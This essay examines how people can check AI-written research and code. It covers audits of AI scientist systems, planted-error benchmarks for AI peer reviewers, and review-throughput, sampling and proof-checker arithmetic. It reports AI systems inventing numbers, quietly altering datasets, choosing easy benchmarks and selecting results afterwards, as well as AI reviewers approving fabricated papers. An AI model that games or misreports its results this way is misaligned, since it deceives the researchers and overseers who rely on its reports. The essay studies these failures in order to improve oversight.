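Auditors of systems that write whole papers know that AI produced the work. In 2025 Beel and colleagues evaluated the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that proposes experiments, runs them and writes up the results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* that coding errors caused 5 of the system's 12 proposed experiments to fail. The other seven produced manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

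The system also described established techniques as new, covered earlier research poorly, left some sections unfinished, and omitted some figures. A reviewer would notice a missing figure at once and might then read the rest more carefully. The same wrong numbers would be more dangerous in a manuscript with no visible gaps, and newer systems write much tidier papers.

Seven manuscripts are too few to estimate the fault rate usefully, since four out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 18% and 90%. The evaluation also covered an early system. More importantly, Beel and colleagues were looking for faults, so they measured how often the system produced a bad paper rather than how often a reviewer would have approved one.

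Some AI-written papers have passed real peer review. Luo and colleagues list 2025 acceptances at ICLR workshops and at the main conference of ACL, which covers language technology. People helped with these papers to varying degrees. Since human reviewers catch perhaps a third of major errors in human-written papers, acceptance is weak evidence that an AI-written paper is sound.

### Faults that do not show in the paper

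Luo and colleagues tested two research systems, Agent Laboratory and a later version of the AI Scientist, for four faults that can make results look better than they are. They invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Each example was a string of coloured shapes, and the systems had to develop a method for predicting whether the string obeyed a hidden rule.

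| Possible fault | Test | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Pick 4 of 20 datasets, given the best earlier score on each | Tended to pick datasets with high earlier scores, or the first few in the list |
| Training on test data | Work with data in which some labels were wrong | Did not use the test data, but sometimes created or cut down datasets without mentioning it in the paper |
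| Misusing metrics | Choose among several suitable measures of success | Did not pick flattering measures, but were influenced by their order and sometimes replaced the one requested |
| Selecting results afterwards | Decide which experiments to report | Favoured experiments with strong test results, even if the training or validation results were weak |

Luo and colleagues flipped a random 20% of the labels so that they could detect leaked test data without seeing the leak happen. A method that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would disagree with a fifth of the test labels and score about 80%. A much higher score would mean that the system had used the flipped labels, which it could only have got from the test data. A reviewer of real research has no such ceiling to compare a score with.

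The most serious of these findings is that results were selected after the experiments were run. Suppose a system tries 40 equally good settings, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 1,000 examples. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 40 will be close to 83% on average, and the paper will report an improvement of almost three points that does not exist. Because the code is correct and the score was really obtained, anyone who re-runs the chosen experiment on the same test data will get 83% again.

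Only a record of the other 39 runs would expose this. Luo and colleagues found that logs helped an automated auditor most with choices of benchmark, metric and result, while code helped further when the system's implementation or evaluation differed from its description. Liu and colleagues cite newer figures from the same project, in which the auditor classified 53.7% of cases correctly from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the logs and code.

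The auditor was a language model, so these percentages do not show how well people would do. They do suggest that papers mostly lack the information needed to find such faults, and that reading more carefully cannot make up for that. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code for AI-generated research. That would make a real check possible, though not quick. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's studies had the agent's record and still missed small errors with large consequences.

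### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI could do some of this checking. The World Bank team used to have colleagues review each other's code, but only about 15 people found the time each quarter. Singh and colleagues have since turned the checklists into instructions for an AI agent, with more than 60 checks. The agent found all three errors in a small package they made up to test it, but that test was too easy to show how it would do on a real project.

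Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues published a harder test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, in November 2026. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general problems, such as an abstract that contradicted the text. Each altered copy of a paper contained at most four errors. Twelve AI systems reviewed the papers, and the table shows the share of errors that six of them caught.

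| AI reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, which checks claims with separate tools | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on conference reviews | 1.1% | 1.7% |

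An "AI review" can therefore involve very different amounts of checking. Claude Code used the same model and had the same tools in both rows, but its detection rate more than doubled when it received detailed instructions. When it was asked in one sentence to write a referee report, it could have run calculations and looked up cited papers, but on the astrophysics papers it only read the text and replied. A researcher who asks an agent to "review this paper" may get a fluent report based on very little checking.

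Claude Code could retrieve cited papers, but in astrophysics it never did, even with detailed instructions, and it caught 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which has to retrieve the papers, caught 47%. Compulsory retrieval brought no clear advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on unaltered copies of the papers. In astrophysics, less than 9% of each system's flags were clearly false, except for two small open models. In machine learning, the three general models with detailed instructions did worse, at 11.5% to 22.7%. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. In machine learning, two thirds of the stronger systems' mathematics flags were false, and a person who can't follow the mathematics would have no way to tell which flags to believe.

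The best systems' scores can't fairly be compared with the 25% to 33% of the *BMJ*'s reviewers, though they are much higher. Zubeldia and colleagues tested no human reviewers. They also excluded missing controls, inadequate experiments and doubtful interpretations, which are much of what journals want reviewers to notice. Language models decided which errors each review had caught, and humans checked those decisions for only one paper. Zubeldia's team also built Skepthical.

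A similar benchmark in psychology suggests that AI reviewers are weakest at noticing missing information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, but Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up if someone combined the reviews. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

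An undisclosed change to a dataset, or 39 unreported runs, is also an omission. Luo's research systems produced these faults, and an AI reviewer that reads only the paper is likely to miss them for much the same reason a person would. Using several AI reviewers may not help much if they tend to miss the same things. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes.

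Reviewers can also find a fault and fail to act on it. Liu and colleagues describe BadScientist, a study in which agents wrote papers about experiments that had never taken place. The AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some reviews raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. If an editor uses only the score, those concerns have no effect on the decision.

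### Paid experts against Claude

Other studies compare the quality of human and AI reviews. The most ambitious is King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). They took 124 manuscripts from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on papers before they are submitted to a journal. The service had collected 134 reviews, which authors rated highly. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same guidelines as the experts and once with web access and special instructions.

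A different model, GPT-5.5, compared the reviews and preferred the AI reviews on every criterion. Former journal editors judged a sample and also preferred the AI reviews. King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the computational biologist Heng Li objects that AI models make similar judgments, so one model is poorly suited to evaluating another. King and Worthington had anticipated part of this objection and tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Their test addresses a preference for AI prose, but not the possibility that both models give weight to the same points and miss the same problems.

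Li also argues that the editors had not read the papers closely enough to judge a review's scientific depth, an objection that matters more for oversight. An editor who doesn't already know about a fatal flaw can see that a review is clear, thorough and polite, but not that it missed the flaw. King and Worthington checked the claims that reviews made, which reveals false alarms but not missed flaws. Their study is good evidence that AI reviews can be more useful to authors than expert reviews, but it shows little about whether AI or expert reviewers would catch more errors.

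Planted errors are a better test of whether reviewers notice mistakes. In October 2026 Brian and colleagues inserted errors into reports of clinical trials and compared how many of them different reviewers found. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but says the exercise has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences, where reviewers must judge whether the work addresses the right question and supports its main claim. That is a fair objection to using such a study to judge peer review as a whole, but it is weaker when the question is whether anybody would notice a wrong number in an agent's paper.

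Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally don't judge AI reviews to be better than human ones, but the evidence Li cites is mixed. In one study, authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. At the AAAI-26 conference, where each of 22,977 papers received an AI review as well as human ones, the authors who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews in more categories. They also complained that the AI reviews were nitpicking, wordy and weak at judging the big picture. Li concedes that authors may like some reviews because they ask for less work.

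A journal or research group is likely to use both AI and human review, with the AI review first. The human reviewer may then look only into what the AI raised, as the radiologists in Taib's experiment seem to have done. A randomised experiment tested something close to this by dividing 288 researchers into 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social-science results without AI, with AI assistance, or by giving an AI minimal guidance. AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as teams working without AI, but found significantly fewer major errors. The experiment used earlier models than Zubeldia or King and Worthington did, and better models might reverse the result. It is still a reason to have people record their own objections before they open the AI's review.

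## How much output a reviewer can really check

Anyone who records their own objections before opening an AI's review has to read the work first, and a person can only read so much. AI agents can exceed that limit because they work fast, produce a lot, and increasingly produce things that are hard to follow. A research group can wait until morning to review fast output and can divide a large output among more people, but extra people don't help with a proof that none of them understands.

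### When output arrives faster than review

An agent's speed does little harm if nothing depends on its output until someone has checked it. An analysis that took an agent ten minutes is no harder to review than the same analysis that took a student a month.

The risk comes from work that goes ahead in the meantime. Manji reports that an agent at Bashi AI merged a chain of seven pull requests into one another in 58 seconds. For six of them, tests on the merged version did not begin until 8 to 11 minutes later. Those tests all passed, and the combined change still needed an engineer's approval before it could enter the main version, so merging early did no damage.

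Delayed review does more harm in research because each result shapes the next experiment. Suppose an agent finishes an experiment every two hours and its reviewer checks once a day. If the first experiment used leaked test data, the agent may have built eleven more on it before anyone notices. The group can make the agent wait for each review, which gives up much of its speed, or accept sometimes throwing away a day of its work.

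### How fast people can read code

A study at Cisco, completed in May 2006, measured how fast programmers can usefully review code. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product, and their review software logged the lines, hours and defects in 2,500 reviews. Smart Bear, which sold that software, ran the study and summarised it in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, on AgileConnection.

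Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a change was longer than 200 lines, and Smart Bear set the absolute maximum at 400. It recommended reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and concluded that a reviewer reading more than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code at all. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reports that reviewers get the best results at about 300 lines an hour or less and become much less effective after about an hour.

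These limits are rules of thumb. Nobody planted defects, so a low count could mean that the reviewer missed them or that there were few to find. Long changes often contain repetitive code, and a sensible reviewer reads simple code quickly. But even 300 lines an hour leaves 12 seconds for each line, which is not much time to work out whether the code matches the method in a paper.

The Cisco team could just about keep up at that rate. The reviews covered 3.2 million lines of code, which would take about 10,700 hours to read, or roughly an hour per developer per working day.

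Explanations might let reviewers read faster. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the code beforehand, and the reviewers found hardly any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers had checked only what the notes mentioned. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers disputed the notes and considered other parts of the code. This may not hold for AI agents, which can write fluent notes without re-examining the code.

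### Eight reviewers and 40,000 lines

Suppose a group has eight reviewers who each spend two hours a day reading code at 300 lines an hour. Together they can read 4,800 lines a day, which is enough if the group's agents produce 4,000. If output rises to 40,000 lines, they can read 12% of it. If they try to cover all of it in the same 16 hours, they can spend 1.4 seconds on each line instead of 12.

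The group can let the unread work pile up, read a sample and accept the rest, or approve everything after a glance. The table shows the result of each policy after 20 working days.

| Policy | Lines read properly | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 96,000 | 704,000 lines waiting, or 147 working days of reading |
| Sample | 96,000 | 704,000 lines in use that nobody has read |
| Approve after a glance | None | 800,000 lines in use, at 1.4 seconds each |

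Even if better tools doubled the reading rate, the reviewers could read only 24% of the output. Reading all of it at the current rate would take 67 people.

A queue keeps approvals meaningful but wastes most of what the agents produce. Sampling is honest as long as the group records which outputs nobody has read. If it marks every output "approved", its records will look the same as those of a group that glances at everything.

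At 1.4 seconds per line, a reviewer covers 2,500 lines an hour, well above the speed at which Smart Bear thought reviewers were no longer reading. This can happen without reviewers becoming bored or too trusting. The rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues measured built up over weeks or months, but if the group insists on approving everything with the same staff, the sign-off becomes nominal on the day the output jumps.

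Bashi AI shows signs of more than one of these outcomes. As merges rose from 45 to 129 a week, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. Manji doesn't attribute the delay to reading, because the company had also tightened its approval rule and changed how it merged code. On a median day, a reviewer gave 6.5 approvals. Manji's example of a typical agent-assisted change has 922 changed lines, so reading 6.5 such changes at 300 lines an hour would take 20 hours. This is a rough figure because many changes were smaller, but it fits what one engineer told Manji, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

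### How much AI now produces

Anthropic's output has grown more than the tenfold increase in the example. In an amended securities filing, the company said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500, and a reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need 15 hours to read them. Lines of code measure useful work poorly, and some of the growth may be tests or code that nobody will keep, but a reviewer has to read the code to find out.

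*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) also reports that the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure looks more like a peak than an average. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. At that peak, one minute of human review per change would take about 500 hours a day.

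Anthropic says its bottleneck is now the systems that store, build and test its code, which it built for the amount of code humans write. It adds that every bottleneck it removes immediately leads to more code. A group that speeds up its reviews may therefore not shorten its queue for long.

The share of research that people only supervise has also grown. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026). To produce the estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude research and grade how far AI had taken over each type of task (IT之家, 2026). The estimate therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own role, though grading errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

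Scientific conferences face a similar problem. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Nobody knows how many of them were mostly written by AI. The organisers tripled the programme committee to 28,000 people, so there were about a third fewer papers per member. But at least two thirds of the members can't have served the year before, and the larger committee was not necessarily more expert.

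AAAI added AI reviews to the human ones, and producing them all took less than 24 hours. In a survey of committee members and chairs, about one in seven respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation, while more than half said it had not.

### What a proof checker settles

A long proof can be too difficult for even a large panel of reviewers to check fully. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a large team later rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step, and finished in 2014.

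In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or a century for one agent running nonstop. No group of people could review all of that work, but they don't need to because a computer has checked the proof.

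A proof checker for a formal language such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by fixed rules. It works the same way whether the proof is ten lines long or a million. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however the agents produced the proof.

A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. One correct formal version is that for every number *n* there is a prime *p* greater than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the agent leaves out "greater than *n*", the statement requires only one pair, so 3 and 5 are enough to prove it. The checker would rightly accept that proof, but the proof wouldn't answer the mathematician's question.

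The same care applies to the fluid equations. OpenAI's theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published a proof that answers a separate question, whether the speeds can become infinite without such a force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Someone who hears only that a computer has checked "the Navier–Stokes proof" can't tell which theorem was checked. The reviewer also has to check the definitions behind the statement and the list of axioms used, in case an agent has assumed the hard part.

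This is a much smaller job than reading the proof. If the statement and its definitions took 300 lines and the proof 300,000, the first would take an hour at the code reviewers' rate and the second 1,000 hours. (Advanced mathematics is denser than most code, so both would probably take longer.)

No checker can establish whether a theorem was worth proving. Lotz and Wenzel argue that predefined criteria can't determine how much a research question matters, so researchers have to judge that themselves. They also repeat Tao's warning about a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. If people can give any question to an AI, they may lose their sense of which questions are hard and which are fruitful.

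### Why an experiment has no proof checker

The claim that removing duplicate documents makes a classifier more accurate doesn't follow from any axioms. A program could prove that the agent's code removes every document identical to another, but not that "identical" is the right meaning of "duplicate" or that the improvement would appear with other data.

AI can automate part of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But the audit of economics and political science articles showed that code can contain serious errors and still reproduce the published numbers.

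A reviewer can check some performance claims almost mechanically. If an agent says that its classifier is 87% accurate, the reviewer can run it on documents the agent has never seen, without reading the code. That would expose a leaked test set, but it wouldn't show whether removing duplicates caused the accuracy, which was the original question.

The amount of searching also affects how reliable a result is, unlike in mathematics. If 10,000 agents try to prove a theorem and one succeeds, the other failures don't weaken the proof. If they try 10,000 classifier settings that are all 80% accurate, testing each on 1,000 examples as in the earlier calculation, the best will score almost 85% by luck. With 40 settings, the false gain was less than three points. With more agents, the reviewer also needs a longer record of unreported runs.

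### Samples and automatic tests

A defender of light review could argue that people don't need to read every line of code, just as factory workers don't inspect every screw. Tests can run on all of the output while people examine a sample. Anthropic's Claude Code team works roughly this way. *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) describes layers of automatic checks and AI reviews, with human approval depending on the risk of the change. According to *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026), nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the code in mind.

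Sampling is much better at estimating how many faults there are than at catching them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and a reviewer checks 50 at random. The chance that none of the faulty ones is in the sample is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991) ≈ 0.60.

The reviewer therefore finds at least one fault only about 40% of the time, even if every check is perfect. If the checks catch 30% of faults, about the share of major errors the *BMJ*'s reviewers found, the chance falls to about 14%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to check about 260 outputs perfectly.

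A small sample with no faults is weak evidence of quality. If a reviewer does find a fault, the faults outside the sample remain unless the discovery prompts a wider search. A 5% sample contains 5% of the faults on average, so if the work had ten, about nine and a half would stay in the approved version without that search.

The argument for sampling gets stronger as output grows, but only for estimating the fault rate. If 300 reliable random checks find no faults, a group can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its outputs are faulty, whether it has 10,000 outputs or a million. But a 1% fault rate would leave about 100 faults in the approved work if there were 10,000 outputs, and about 10,000 if there were a million.

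Reviewing the riskiest outputs catches more faults than reviewing a random sample, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how common faults are overall. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further checks, and that the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. This may be a good use of reviewers' limited time, but it can't show what the monitoring failed to flag. To find that out, the company would also need people to read a random sample of unflagged records.

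Automatic tests cover every output but check only what somebody specified. Lotz and Wenzel expect the human task to move from reading lines to defining the criterion, for example by asking whether an agent-written test checks the right thing. This saves a lot of time if one test covers thousands of outputs, but much less if every research task needs a new one.

AI reviewers can look for problems that nobody specified, but they still miss many. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people reviewing code with AI help reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers submitted to a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two accepted about two thirds. These models are old, but a group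 that uses AI to cope with volume should test whether its AI reviewer ever rejects anything.

Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the team's goal as the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or reverts (changes that someone later has to undo). This is close to the reviewer's cost rule, and it makes sense for a product with many users, who soon notice when something breaks. It could go badly wrong in research, where a leaked test set may never cause an incident and nobody reverts an analysis that looks right. A research group with this goal could cut its review time to nothing without seeing any change in its incident or revert counts.

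The group would have to look for silent faults deliberately, and a random sample is one of the few ways to do that. At 25 checks a week, 300 checks would take 12 weeks. If the group caught only 30% of faults, it would need about 1,000 checks with no faults found to have the same confidence. That would take 40 weeks, and by then the group would probably be using a different agent.
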